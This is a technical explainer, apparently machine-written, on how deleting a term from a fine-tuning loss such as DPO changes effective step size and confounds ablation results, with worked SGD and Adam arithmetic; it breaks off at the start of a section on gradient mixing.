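# Effective step size as a confound when a loss term is removed in language-model fine-tuning

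## What changes when a term is removed from a fine-tuning loss

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. It uses a smaller, selected dataset to teach a particular behavior, such as following instructions or giving answers that people prefer. During fine-tuning, an algorithm adjusts the model to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from what the developer wants. Many losses have several terms. To find out which ones matter, researchers usually run an ablation, in which they remove one term, train again with the same settings, and attribute any change in the results to the missing term.

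Removing a term from the loss also changes how far each training update moves the model. A lower score may therefore mean that the model needed the term, or that settings chosen for the original loss moved the model too little or too far under the new one.

### Gradients, steps and distance

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides training after pre-training into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The mechanics of training are the same in all three. Preference fine-tuning is the main case here because researchers often try to remove parts of its losses.

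At each update, the training program computes a gradient, which lists, for each trained parameter, how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, a small number set by the experimenter, and subtracts the result from the parameters. The effective step size is how far the update moves the parameters. Under plain gradient descent, it equals the learning rate times the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient as a vector. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient first, which weakens the effective step size's dependence on the gradient norm but doesn't always eliminate it.

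A loss term is one of the summands or factors that make up the loss. When a loss is a sum, its gradient is the sum of the terms' gradients. Gradient composition is the relative weight of each term and training example in that gradient, regardless of the gradient's overall size.

Most preference training also involves a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The fine-tuned model's displacement is its distance from the reference model. It can be measured as the distance between the two sets of parameters, or by comparing outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is how much more log probability the fine-tuned model assigns to a response than the reference model does, averaged over responses sampled from the fine-tuned model. It is zero for identical models. If a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a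 probability of 50% while the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is about 0.37 (in natural logarithms).

### The DPO loss and its three parts

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a chosen response that a human or AI judge preferred and a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method from an older procedure in which developers train a separate reward model on the preferences, then use reinforcement learning to maximize the reward minus a penalty of beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty keeps the fine-tuned model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it keeps beta as a coefficient inside the loss.

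Write p for the probability that the trained model gives a response, and q for the probability that the reference model gives it. The preference margin is how much more the trained model favors the chosen response than the reference model does:

margin = (log p(chosen) − log q(chosen)) − (log p(rejected) − log q(rejected))

For one pair, the loss is:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta · margin)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as the margin grows. Its gradient is:

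gradient = −beta · sigmoid(−beta · margin) · (gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected))

Training moves against the gradient, which cancels the leading minus sign. What remains has three parts:

- a push that raises the log probability of the chosen response;
- a push that lowers the log probability of the rejected response;
- a weight in front, beta · sigmoid(−beta · margin), which multiplies both.

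These names describe the pushes, not the outcome. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, and the margin grows because the rejected one falls further.

Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the sigmoid is one half. With beta at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, every pair starts with a weight of 0.05. Once a pair reaches a margin of 20, its weight is about 0.012, roughly a quarter of the starting value. A pair with a margin of −20 has a weight of about 0.088.

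Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, rewrite DPO as the sum of a chosen loss and a rejected loss that share this weight, which they treat as a constant when taking the gradient. In this form, a researcher can delete the rejected loss and leave the weight as it was. Removing the rejected response from the original formula also changes the weight, because the margin then contains only the chosen response. Two research teams could therefore both report that they "removed the rejected term" but have trained on different losses.

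The reference model's log probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient terms that raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected response's. They affect only the weight on those terms, as *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) also points out. Training DPO "without the reference model" therefore changes only that weight.

Rafailov and colleagues argued for DPO's per-pair weight by comparing DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. When prompted to summarize Reddit posts, the unlikelihood model produced long strings of the word "when". The weight has two effects. It changes the composition of the gradient by reducing the influence of pairs the model has already learned relative to the others, and it shrinks the whole update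 as margins grow across the dataset. Unlikelihood training loses both effects, and because the log probability of a rejected response can fall without limit, nothing in the loss stops training from lowering it further. The garbled summaries are good evidence that the updates need some limit, but much weaker evidence that the limit has to work pair by pair.

### From the deletion to the score

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns of confounders, influences on a measurement that a researcher can mistake for the effect of the treatment. When the treatment is the deletion of a loss term, the confounding influence arises from the deletion itself:

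1. The deletion changes the gradient composition. This is the change the researcher wanted to study.
2. It also changes the gradient norm. The norm can rise as well as fall, because the terms of a loss may partly cancel each other.
3. The learning rate stays the same, so a different norm produces a different effective step size, to the extent that the optimizer lets the difference through.
4. Over a whole training run, different steps add up to a different displacement from the reference model.
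5. The score depends on displacement. A model that has barely moved performs like the reference model, and one that has moved very far may have lost abilities it had before.

The composition of the loss also affects displacement directly. Two variants (versions of the loss under comparison) can produce steps of equal length and still move the model different distances from its starting point, because updates in similar directions accumulate while those in opposing directions cancel out.

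Some of the clearest evidence of how much step size can do by itself comes from comparisons of variants of LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared them on mathematics and coding tasks at eight learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. Many variants beat plain LoRA at the low end. One of them, LoRA-GA, starts with gradients about 100 times larger, so it can learn at rates where plain LoRA barely changes. At higher learning rates the advantage disappeared, and plain LoRA's best scores were above those of most variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) likewise found that the methods it tested peaked at similar levels, with LoRA-GA needing a learning rate more than ten times lower than plain LoRA. A difference in gradient size can therefore look like a better method when all methods are compared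 at one learning rate. These studies changed how the trainable parameters were set up and kept the loss the same, so they don't show how large the problem is when a loss term is removed.

Step size may also determine which stage of training a researcher sees. Wang and colleagues took a DPO-trained model's final answers and checked whether each half of the loss was pushing toward them at earlier points in training. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen half at first pushed toward those answers and the rejected half pushed away, but later the two swapped roles. If this pattern is general, a variant with a smaller effective step size that stops after the same number of updates may never reach the later stage. Its score would then reflect an early stage of training more than the missing term.

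Published ablations can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) proposed a preference loss and removed its parts one at a time on a 360-million-parameter model, with beta at 0.05. Removing the auxiliary DPO-style term lowered peak accuracy on a standard test suite but slightly raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers. The term may protect knowledge but make style somewhat worse. Alternatively, removing it may have caused training to move the model farther, which raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. Results at a single beta are consistent with both explanations.

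### Three questions that share one name

In other areas of machine learning, "ablation" can mean cutting a component out of a finished network. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), which studies networks that label positions in a sequence, compared this with retraining the network without the component. On real genetic data, cutting put the loss of accuracy at 0.29 and retraining put it at 0.018, a sixteenfold difference. A loss term exists only during training, so nobody can cut it out of a finished model. Its ablation is always a retraining, and someone always has to decide what settings the retraining will use. That decision settles which of three questions the experiment answers:

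- **Deletion:** What happens if the term goes and nothing else changes?
- **Best settings:** What does the term add when each variant runs at the settings that suit it best?
- **Equal displacement:** What does the term add when the variants have moved equally far from the reference model?

The untuned gap, the tuned gap and the gap at equal displacement from the reference model can all differ. In an invented example, the full loss gives a win rate of 60%, and deleting a term while changing nothing else gives 54%, so the untuned gap is 6 points. The researcher then searches for a better learning rate for each variant. The full loss stays at 60% and the reduced loss rises to 59%, so the tuned gap is 1 point. The surviving share, which is the tuned gap divided by the untuned gap, is one sixth. But suppose the model trained with the reduced loss reached 59% only by moving much further from the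 reference model, and scores 57% at the same KL divergence as the model trained with the full loss. The gap at equal displacement is then 3 points.

Which of the three numbers matters most depends on the reader's goal, and none of them is the true effect of the term. Someone who wants the best model for a given budget needs the 1-point figure, while the 3-point figure matters more to someone worried about how much of the original model survives. Rafailov and colleagues took the second view when they compared DPO with other methods, writing that slightly higher reward at much higher KL "is not necessarily desirable".

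Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, classifies hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. A scientific hyperparameter is the one whose effect the experiment measures, here whether the loss includes the term. A nuisance hyperparameter must be optimized separately for each variant to make the comparison fair. A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, so the conclusions may not hold at other values. The learning rate is fixed if the question is what deleting the term does, and a nuisance if the question is how the variants compare at their best settings. Google generally advises treating it as a nuisance, because optimizer settings tend to interact the most with other changes.

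### The case for fixed settings

Most ablations nevertheless keep the settings fixed, and there are good arguments for doing so.

Keeping settings fixed across variants takes less computing power than tuning each one. For a loss with four terms and three random seeds, the full loss and the four deletions take 15 training runs. Trying five learning rates for each variant takes 75. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which criticizes papers for leaving out ablations, acknowledges that even ordinary ones can be impractical with limited computing power. Google also warns that the more nuisance settings a researcher tries to tune, the greater the risk of tuning some variant badly and drawing the wrong conclusion. Fixed settings at least prevent researchers from tuning a favored variant more thoroughly than the others.

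Removing a loss term changes the step that a given learning rate produces, even though the number in the configuration file stays the same. Defenders of the design also point out that the data, seeds, number of updates and learning rate are the same, and that the two training scripts differ by only a line. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that people defend reusing existing settings as fair and economical, and accepts the practice if the code is trustworthy, its results represent the baseline well, and the comparison involves either a simple alteration or complete systems. Deleting a term is a very simple alteration, but the same paper lists untuned ablations among the field's common errors, because someone may have tuned the original system with the component in place.

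Deleting a loss term changes both the size and the composition of the update steps. If the question is what the deletion does, the change in step size is part of the answer, and a researcher who corrects for it is studying an intervention that nobody would make by accident. In the language of causal inference, the deletion has a total effect on the score, and part of that effect comes through step size. Step size becomes a confound only when the researcher claims that the score changed because of what the model learned from the term. If a higher learning rate would restore the score after the deletion, the term mostly helped by making the steps larger, which can be done without it.

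A fixed-settings ablation can therefore support a claim such as "in this recipe, at this learning rate and beta, removing the term lowers the score by 6 points", which is useful to anyone who runs the recipe unchanged. It cannot show that the term is necessary, that it carries information the other terms lack, or that one term matters more than another, since each deletion may disturb the step by a different amount. A result of no change is also ambiguous, because a harmful change in composition and a helpful change in step size can offset each other. The comparison is biased toward whichever loss the settings were tuned for, so it favors keeping the term if they were tuned for the full loss and leaving it out if they were tuned for a simpler loss to which the term was later added.

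Google allows holding an optimizer setting constant when there is strong evidence that it does not interact with the change under study. Removing a loss term presumably does interact with the learning rate, because the term contributes to the gradient, which the learning rate multiplies.

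## How removing or rescaling a term changes the step under plain gradient descent

Under plain gradient descent, lengthening the gradient lengthens the step by the same factor. In practice, researchers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each update. Most language-model fine-tuning uses Adam, which cancels some of the effects described here, but the arithmetic is much easier to follow with SGD.

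### Rescaling the whole loss and rescaling one term

Suppose a researcher multiplies the whole loss by a positive constant c. The gradient becomes c times as long everywhere, so each update is:

new parameters = old parameters − (learning rate · c) · gradient of the original loss

Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss by a positive constant c changes each update in the same way as multiplying the learning rate by c. Halving the loss and doubling the learning rate therefore reproduces every update of the original run. Rescaling the whole loss doesn't change which parameters minimize it.

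Multiplying a single term does more. If the loss is L1 + w · L2, its gradient is:

gradient = gradient of L1 + w · gradient of L2

Changing w changes the length of this sum and usually its direction. It usually moves the minimum too, because the two parts cancel at a different point when one of them is stronger. Deleting the second term sets w to 0.

An invented model with a single parameter, x, shows how easy it is to confuse the two effects. The first loss term, x²/2, is lowest at x = 0, the second, (x − 4)²/2, is lowest at x = 4, and their sum is lowest at x = 2. Training starts at x = 10 with a learning rate of 0.1. With both terms, the first gradient is 10 + 6 = 16 and the first step is 1.6. Without the second term, the gradient is 10 and the step is 1.0. After ten updates, the model trained on both terms has reached 2.86, and the model trained on the first term alone only 3.49.

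A researcher who scores both models on the first term would conclude that the second term helped, even though that term's minimum is at 4. At a learning rate of 0.2, the ranking reverses. The model trained on the first term alone reaches 1.07 and the model trained on both reaches 2.05, so the second term had helped only by making the steps longer.

In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) showed that when a network learns several tasks at once under SGD, the coefficient on each task's loss acts as a learning rate for that task. This also holds for SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each update. When they multiplied one task's loss by 10 in a small test network, the initial updates to the parameters trained only by that task were 10 times as large. Their other experiments are in computer vision, but the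 algebra holds for any sum of losses.

A term's coefficient thus determines both how much the term counts in the final compromise and how fast training learns it. Deleting a term sets its learning rate to zero and doesn't change the learning rates of the other terms, which is probably the best argument for keeping the overall learning rate fixed in an ablation. The one-parameter example shows the weakness of that argument, because the first term kept its learning rate of 0.1 but the second term no longer added to each step.

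### How much of a deletion is a change of scale

To correct for step size, a researcher has to separate the change in scale from the change in composition when a term is deleted, and how they separate the two depends on a convention.

The change in scale from deleting L2 depends on how we define scale, even though the pair of training runs is the same. If we treat L1 + L2 as twice the average of the two terms, deleting L2 halves the scale and shifts the composition from an even mix to L1 alone, so compensating requires doubling the learning rate. If we instead define the scale as the coefficient of L1, it stays at 1, so the deletion changes only the composition and the learning rate should stay the same.

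The way a loss is written can determine whether removing one term also rescales the other, which is easy to overlook. Some papers write a two-term loss as L1 + w · L2 and others as (1 − w) · L1 + w · L2. Lowering w from 0.5 to 0 removes L2 in both forms, but it leaves the coefficient of L1 at 1 in the first and doubles it from 0.5 to 1 in the second.

A researcher can also use the gradient norm as the scale. It fits the definition of effective step size and doesn't depend on how the formula is written. However, the researcher has to measure it, it changes during training, and it depends on the angle between the gradients of the two terms.

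### Two gradients that partly cancel

In DPO, write a for the gradient of log p(chosen) and b for the gradient of log p(rejected). Apart from the weight in front, the update follows the difference a − b. The length of that difference is:

norm of (a − b) = √(|a|² + |b|² − 2 · |a| · |b| · cosine)

Here |a| and |b| are the norms of the two gradients. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. If both norms are 10, deleting either half always leaves a gradient of norm 10, but the starting point varies a great deal:

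| Cosine between a and b | Norm with both halves | Norm after deleting one half | Change in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17.3 | 10 | 0.58 times |
| 0 | 14.1 | 10 | 0.71 times |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 10 | none |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 10 | 1.6 times |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 times |

Removing a term can make the steps longer. At a cosine of −0.8, keeping the first step at its original length would require cutting the learning rate to 0.63 of its value, whereas the convention based on the average of the terms calls for doubling it.

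The two halves can have different norms. If the rejected gradient has norm 15 and the chosen one norm 10, with a cosine of 0.8 between them, the full difference has norm 9.2. Deleting the rejected half raises the norm to 10, and deleting the chosen half raises it to 15. If an ablation deleted each half in turn at the same learning rate, the first step would therefore be 50% longer in the run without the chosen half.

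The direction also changes, most of all when the halves are closely aligned. With equal norms and a cosine of 0.8, the full DPO step points about 72 degrees away from the step that raises only the chosen response's probability, so the two updates remain very different even after their lengths are matched. At a cosine of 0, the angle is 45 degrees.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived what one small step does to each response. To a first approximation, the log probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to |a|² minus the inner product of a and b, which is |a| · |b| · cosine. The log probability of the rejected response changes in proportion to the inner product minus |b|². With both norms at 10 and a cosine of 0.8, the inner product is 80. In units of the learning rate times the DPO weight, the results are:

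| Update | Chosen log probability | Rejected log probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | +20 | −20 | +40 |
| Chosen half only | +100 | +80 | +20 |
| Rejected half only | −80 | −100 | +20 |

Without the rejected half, the parameters move further at each step but the margin grows half as fast. The rejected response also becomes more likely, because most of the changes that make the chosen response more likely do the same for the rejected one. The same formulas show why DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. If the chosen and rejected gradients have norms of 10 and 15 and a cosine of 0.8, their inner product is 120, so one step changes the chosen log probability by −20 and the rejected one by −105.

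### Why the chosen and rejected gradients are often aligned

Two responses to the same prompt usually share a language, a topic and many words. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which fine-tuning changes the probability of a response according to a weighted sum of its features. In that model, the DPO update follows the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, so their shared features cancel. If a researcher removes the rejected-response term, the shared features no longer cancel, and much of each step may go into making this general kind of response more likely.

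Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of shared words by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the chosen and rejected responses were a single word each ("Positive" or "Negative"), the cosine between their gradients soon became negative and stayed negative. When both responses continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the cosine was positive, and it was higher for longer shared endings. At the level of individual words, the cosine between the gradients for "positive" and "negative" was negative, and the cosines for some of the shared words were close to 1.

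The theory gives the same result for single words. If a model assigns equal probability to M words and only its last layer is trained, the cosine between the gradients for two of those words is −1/(M − 1), which is slightly negative when M is large. The gradients for different words therefore oppose each other slightly, while those for shared words in similar contexts align strongly.

These formulas describe one small step, and Yuan and colleagues found that the formulas don't always predict the result of a whole run. In their experiments with shared endings, the chosen response became less likely even though the measured gradients met the condition for it to become more likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation was too loose.

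The alignment also changes as the model learns. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies the inner product of the two gradients as a neural tangent kernel, which roughly measures how similar the model's current representations of the two responses are. The cosine at the first update may therefore differ greatly from the cosine at the ten-thousandth update or on another dataset. Pairs of responses that differ by a small edit should have higher cosines than pairs of unrelated responses.

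Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient often has the larger norm. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) seem to reach a similar conclusion by theory alone. They divide each response's probability by its probability under the reference model, and find that the DPO loss is more sensitive to this ratio for the rejected response once training has begun to separate the pair. However, this result depends on measuring sensitivity to probabilities. The loss is equally sensitive to the two responses' log probabilities, so any difference in gradient norm has to come from how the model's parameters affect those log probabilities, which Feng and colleagues did not study.

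Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that SGD averages the gradients of all pairs in a batch, and that gradients from different pairs also partly cancel. A researcher therefore can't infer the gradient norm of a typical pair from that of the batch. To predict how a deletion will change the step, a researcher should average the weighted gradients of the chosen and rejected halves separately over the batch, then compare the two averages.

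### The weight shrinks at a different pace

The DPO weight, beta · sigmoid(−beta · margin), falls as the margin grows. Deleting a loss term changes how fast the margin grows, so it also changes the weight used in later steps.

In the example with norms of 10 and a cosine of 0.8, the margin grows half as fast without the rejected term. Suppose the researcher keeps the same formula for the weight, so that it still depends on the full margin. If the two gradients stayed constant, the weight would take twice as many updates to fall to any given value. Each update would also be 1.6 times as long as the full-loss update at the same weight, so by the time the weight reached that value, the reduced loss would have moved the parameters about 3.2 times as far as the full loss.

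If another researcher removes the rejected response from the formula, the weight depends only on how much more likely the chosen response has become. That quantity grows by 100 units where the full margin grew by 40, so the weight falls 2.5 times as fast. When the weight reaches the same value as under the full loss, the parameters have moved only 0.63 times as far.

The first steps under these two deletions are identical, but one model moves about five times as far as the other by the time its weight has shrunk by the same amount. At a cosine of 0, the two versions would behave alike. Real gradients don't stay constant, so these figures show only the direction and rough size of the effect.

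### What happens when only beta changes

Changing beta is a simpler test of scale than deleting a term, because it doesn't alter the balance between the chosen and rejected halves of each pair. Beta appears twice in the weight, once in front, where it multiplies the whole gradient, and once inside the sigmoid, where it controls how quickly the weight falls as a pair's margin grows. Researchers usually think of beta as the strength of the penalty on KL divergence, so they expect a smaller beta to let the model move further from the reference model.

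Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, using about 36,000 preference pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. The runs used SGD with a learning rate of 0.0002, a batch size of 24 and five random seeds for each of four values of beta. At the start of training, the average size of the gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2% over a 20-fold range, as the DPO formula implies.

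The final KL divergence rose with beta before falling, although it is usually expected to fall as beta rises. It was 0.04 per token at a beta of 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The smallest betas made the steps so small that the model barely moved.

The run at 0.002 also shows that the first step can be a poor guide to the rest of a run. Its initial gradient was a fifth of the size of the gradient at 0.01, but after the third epoch (pass through the data) it overtook the other run in both gradient size and KL divergence. Two variants matched only at the first update could therefore end up at very different distances from the reference model.

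### Where training stops

Kruzhilov explains this pattern with a simple model of when training stops making progress. Suppose updates on a pair become negligible once the weight falls to some small threshold, tau. The stopping point is then:

beta · sigmoid(−beta · margin) = tau

Since sigmoid(−z) is 1/(1 + e^z), this rearranges to e^(beta · margin) = beta/tau − 1, and so:

final margin = (1/beta) · log(beta/tau − 1)

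The weight starts at beta/2. If beta is at most 2 · tau, the weight is already at or below the threshold tau before the first update, so the model should stay near its starting point. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, raising beta increases the initial weight but also makes the sigmoid shrink at a smaller margin.

With v = beta/tau − 1, the final margin is log(v) / (tau · (1 + v)). It is largest where log(v) = 1 + 1/v, which gives v ≈ 3.59 and a beta of about 4.6 · tau. For larger beta, the final margin declines roughly as log(beta/tau)/beta.

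Kruzhilov then ran a denser sweep with one to five seeds at each beta. The table compares some of the results with the stopping formula, using Kruzhilov's fitted tau of 0.000637. The formula gives an upper limit for a single pair, and the average over many pairs is lower, so the last column shows the limit multiplied by a fitted factor of 0.35.

| Beta | KL per token | Average margin | Fitted formula |
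|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | dead zone |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | dead zone |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 133 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 150 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 94 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 60 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 7 |

The formula fits the rise and fall fairly well, but Kruzhilov estimated tau from this same sweep, once from the location of the peak (0.000599) and once from the shape of the margin curve (0.000637). The agreement between the two estimates shows that the model is consistent with the data it was fitted to, but testing its predictions would require a new sweep. Tau also combines several effects, including gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the limited length of the run. The peak at 0.0025 is therefore specific to this setup and is not a guide to choosing beta elsewhere.

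The model still moves in the dead zone, and its KL divergence was larger at a beta of 0.001, which is inside the zone, than at 0.02. Above the peak, KL divergence changed in the direction usually expected, with every decrease in beta increasing it. DPO's common values, such as 0.1, are well above the peak. In the sweep, displacement at those values depends on beta less strongly than the penalty interpretation suggests. Between 0.3 and 0.01, beta fell 30-fold, but the average margin rose only about sixfold.

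Kruzhilov also trained only LoRA's small set of added parameters, on models of up to 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models or when all parameters are trained. The sweep used SGD, and Adam hides most of the effect at ordinary values of beta. No run deleted a term, but if the stopping model carries over to deletions, tau would probably change as well, because it depends on how much each update moves the margin. A beta near the peak for the full loss could then be far from the peak for the reduced loss.

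### Taking beta out of the step size

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by beta and subtract a constant, so that the loss is 0 when the margin is 0:

normalized loss = (1/beta) · log((1 + e^(−beta · margin)) / 2)

For any beta above 0, this has the same minimum as the standard loss. Its weight is sigmoid(−beta · margin), which starts at one half for every beta. Beta now controls only how quickly the weight falls as the margin grows. With a fixed threshold, the stopping point becomes a constant divided by beta, so the dead zone and the peak disappear. As beta approaches 0, the loss becomes a straight line in the margin, and its weight stays at one half. Kruzhilov found training less stable in this limit than at any beta above 0.

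Dividing the loss by beta makes its gradient longer by a factor of 1/beta, so the learning rate has to shrink to match:

lr_norm = beta · lr_standard

With a beta of 0.01, for example, a learning rate of 0.0002 for the standard loss becomes 0.000002 for the normalized one. Kruzhilov compared the two forms at these settings using eight pairs of seeds. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate adjusted for response length was 54.7% for the standard loss and 55.5% for the normalized one. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the strictest scores were 80.1% and 81.2%, respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant, although eight pairs are too few to rule out a small one. The two forms should produce the same updates under SGD, so the comparison mainly confirms that the code matches the algebra. Kruzhilov doesn't present the normalized loss as better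 than a well-tuned standard one.

This lets a researcher change beta without also changing the initial step. It also makes loss curves easier to compare, since two standard DPO runs can have almost the same loss while their KL divergences differ severalfold.

The choice of form also affects the apparent result of a sweep over beta. With the learning rate fixed, Kruzhilov's stopping model predicts that as beta falls, the final margin peaks under the standard loss but keeps rising under the normalized one. The two losses have the same minimum at each beta, so the difference comes entirely from how beta enters the step size.

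Comparisons between preference losses can have the same problem. Kruzhilov lists several relatives of DPO, including SimPO and KTO, whose gradients are also multiplied by beta. IPO replaces DPO's sigmoid with the squared distance between the margin and a target of 1/(2 · beta). Its initial gradient with respect to the margin has size 1/beta, so lowering beta makes the first step longer rather than shorter. At a beta of 0.1, that gradient is 10 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO, so under SGD with the same learning rate, IPO's first step would be 200 times as long.

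## What Adam, gradient clipping and weight decay cancel and what they leave

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradient. This mostly corrects for a constant change in gradient scale. But deleting a loss term also changes how the remaining gradients combine and how noisy they are, and both can change the size of Adam's steps. An ablation that keeps the training settings fixed can therefore change the step size as well as the direction of training.

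### Why a constant factor cancels

Adam keeps two running averages for every trained parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed the following update, shown here with their default decay rates:

m = 0.9 · previous m + 0.1 · gradient

v = 0.999 · previous v + 0.001 · gradient²

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate · m / (√v + epsilon)

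Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them for the resulting bias before using them. Epsilon, usually 0.00000001, prevents division by zero. The two decay rates, which papers often call beta1 and beta2, are unrelated to DPO's beta.

Suppose a researcher multiplies the whole loss by a positive constant c. Every gradient becomes c times as large, so m becomes c · m and v becomes c² · v. If epsilon is negligible, the update is:

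learning rate · (c · m) / √(c² · v) = learning rate · m / √v

The first update is therefore the same as in the original run, so both runs have the same parameters after it. The next gradient is again exactly c times as large, and the same argument applies to every later update. Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023), in *Unit Scaling*, rely on a similar equivalence when they insert fixed scaling factors into a network to keep its numbers within the range of 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

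Adam cancels differences in gradient scale at the first update. After bias correction, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly the learning rate. Deleting half of the DPO loss can change the length of the first step under plain gradient descent, but under Adam it changes only the direction in which some parameters move. IPO's first step, which was far longer than DPO's in the SGD example, is the same length as DPO's under Adam.

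The form of a paper's loss also matters less with Adam. L1 + w · L2 and (1 − w) · L1 + w · L2 both reduce to a multiple of L1 when w is 0, and Adam's step size doesn't depend on the multiple.

### When epsilon matters

The cancellation fails when gradients are so small that epsilon is no longer negligible. Kruzhilov worked out when this happens in DPO by writing the gradient as beta times a remaining gradient, h. If m_h and v_h are Adam's averages for h, the update is:

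learning rate · m_h / (√v_h + epsilon/beta)

Lowering beta therefore has the same effect as raising epsilon. The two parts of the denominator are equal at a threshold that Kruzhilov calls beta_crit:

beta_crit = epsilon / √v_h

Here √v_h is the root mean square (RMS) of the remaining gradient over recent updates. Epsilon shortens the step to 1/(1 + beta_crit/beta) of the length it would otherwise have, which is half at beta_crit and 90% at nine times beta_crit. When beta is far below beta_crit, the step is proportional to beta, as under SGD.

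Kruzhilov estimated the threshold from the logs of two LoRA runs with deliberately tiny values of beta. One trained Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on the HH-RLHF preference dataset with a beta of 10⁻⁵. The other trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with a beta of 10⁻⁶. The last column applies the formula to the beta in each run:

| Run | Stage | Gradient norm | beta_crit | Share of full step |
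|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | start | 0.000034 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 48% |
| Mamba-2 | end | 0.20 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | over 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | start | 0.000089 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | end | 0.0013 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 96% |

The threshold fell during training because the gradients grew, so epsilon matters most at the start. The cancellation holds for DPO's usual values of beta, between 0.01 and 0.2. Even 0.01 is about 900 times the highest estimate in the table, so epsilon would shorten the step by only about 0.1%.

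The threshold is an average over all parameters, however, so it may understate how much epsilon shrinks updates at very small values of beta. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B learned clearly at a beta of 0.001 but stayed close to the reference model at 10⁻⁶. The formula predicts steps of 61% to 96% of full length at 10⁻⁶, which seems too small a reduction to explain why the model hardly changed. A few parameters with large gradients may have raised the average while epsilon suppressed the updates of many others. At a beta of 0.01, a parameter's gradient would have to be about 900 times smaller than average before epsilon halved its step.

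Researchers can make a similar check for any loss by dividing the gradient norm by the square root of the number of trained parameters, which gives the typical gradient per parameter, and comparing the result with epsilon. With a norm of 1, the typical gradient is about 17,000 times the default epsilon for the 33 million parameters in Kruzhilov's Qwen run, and about 1,200 times for 7 billion trained parameters. Epsilon would remain negligible in both cases if deleting a term divided the norm by three.

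In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that averaging gradients over large batches could make them so small relative to Adam's epsilon that Adam was no longer invariant to the scale of the loss. They fixed this by lowering epsilon to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments. They were training networks that break a language model's internal activity into features, not fine-tuning the language model itself.

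Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained language models of up to 26.8 billion parameters from scratch. They warn that gradients shrink as models get wider, so a fixed value of Adam's epsilon eventually matters. They consider the usual 10⁻⁸ probably acceptable for models with the standard setup and up to a billion parameters, and recommend more care with larger ones. Lowering epsilon did not change results with the standard setup at the sizes they tested, but it helped substantially with a setup whose gradients shrink faster. They also propose Adam-atan2, which replaces Adam's division with an arctangent and needs no epsilon.

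With Adam at ordinary values of beta and epsilon, the pure scale confound is mostly absent, so a constant change in gradient size is unlikely to be the reason an ablation changes the score.

### What happens when a deletion changes the mix

Adam cancels any factor that multiplies a parameter's whole gradient. Deleting a loss term usually changes different parameters' gradients by different factors and can reverse their signs.

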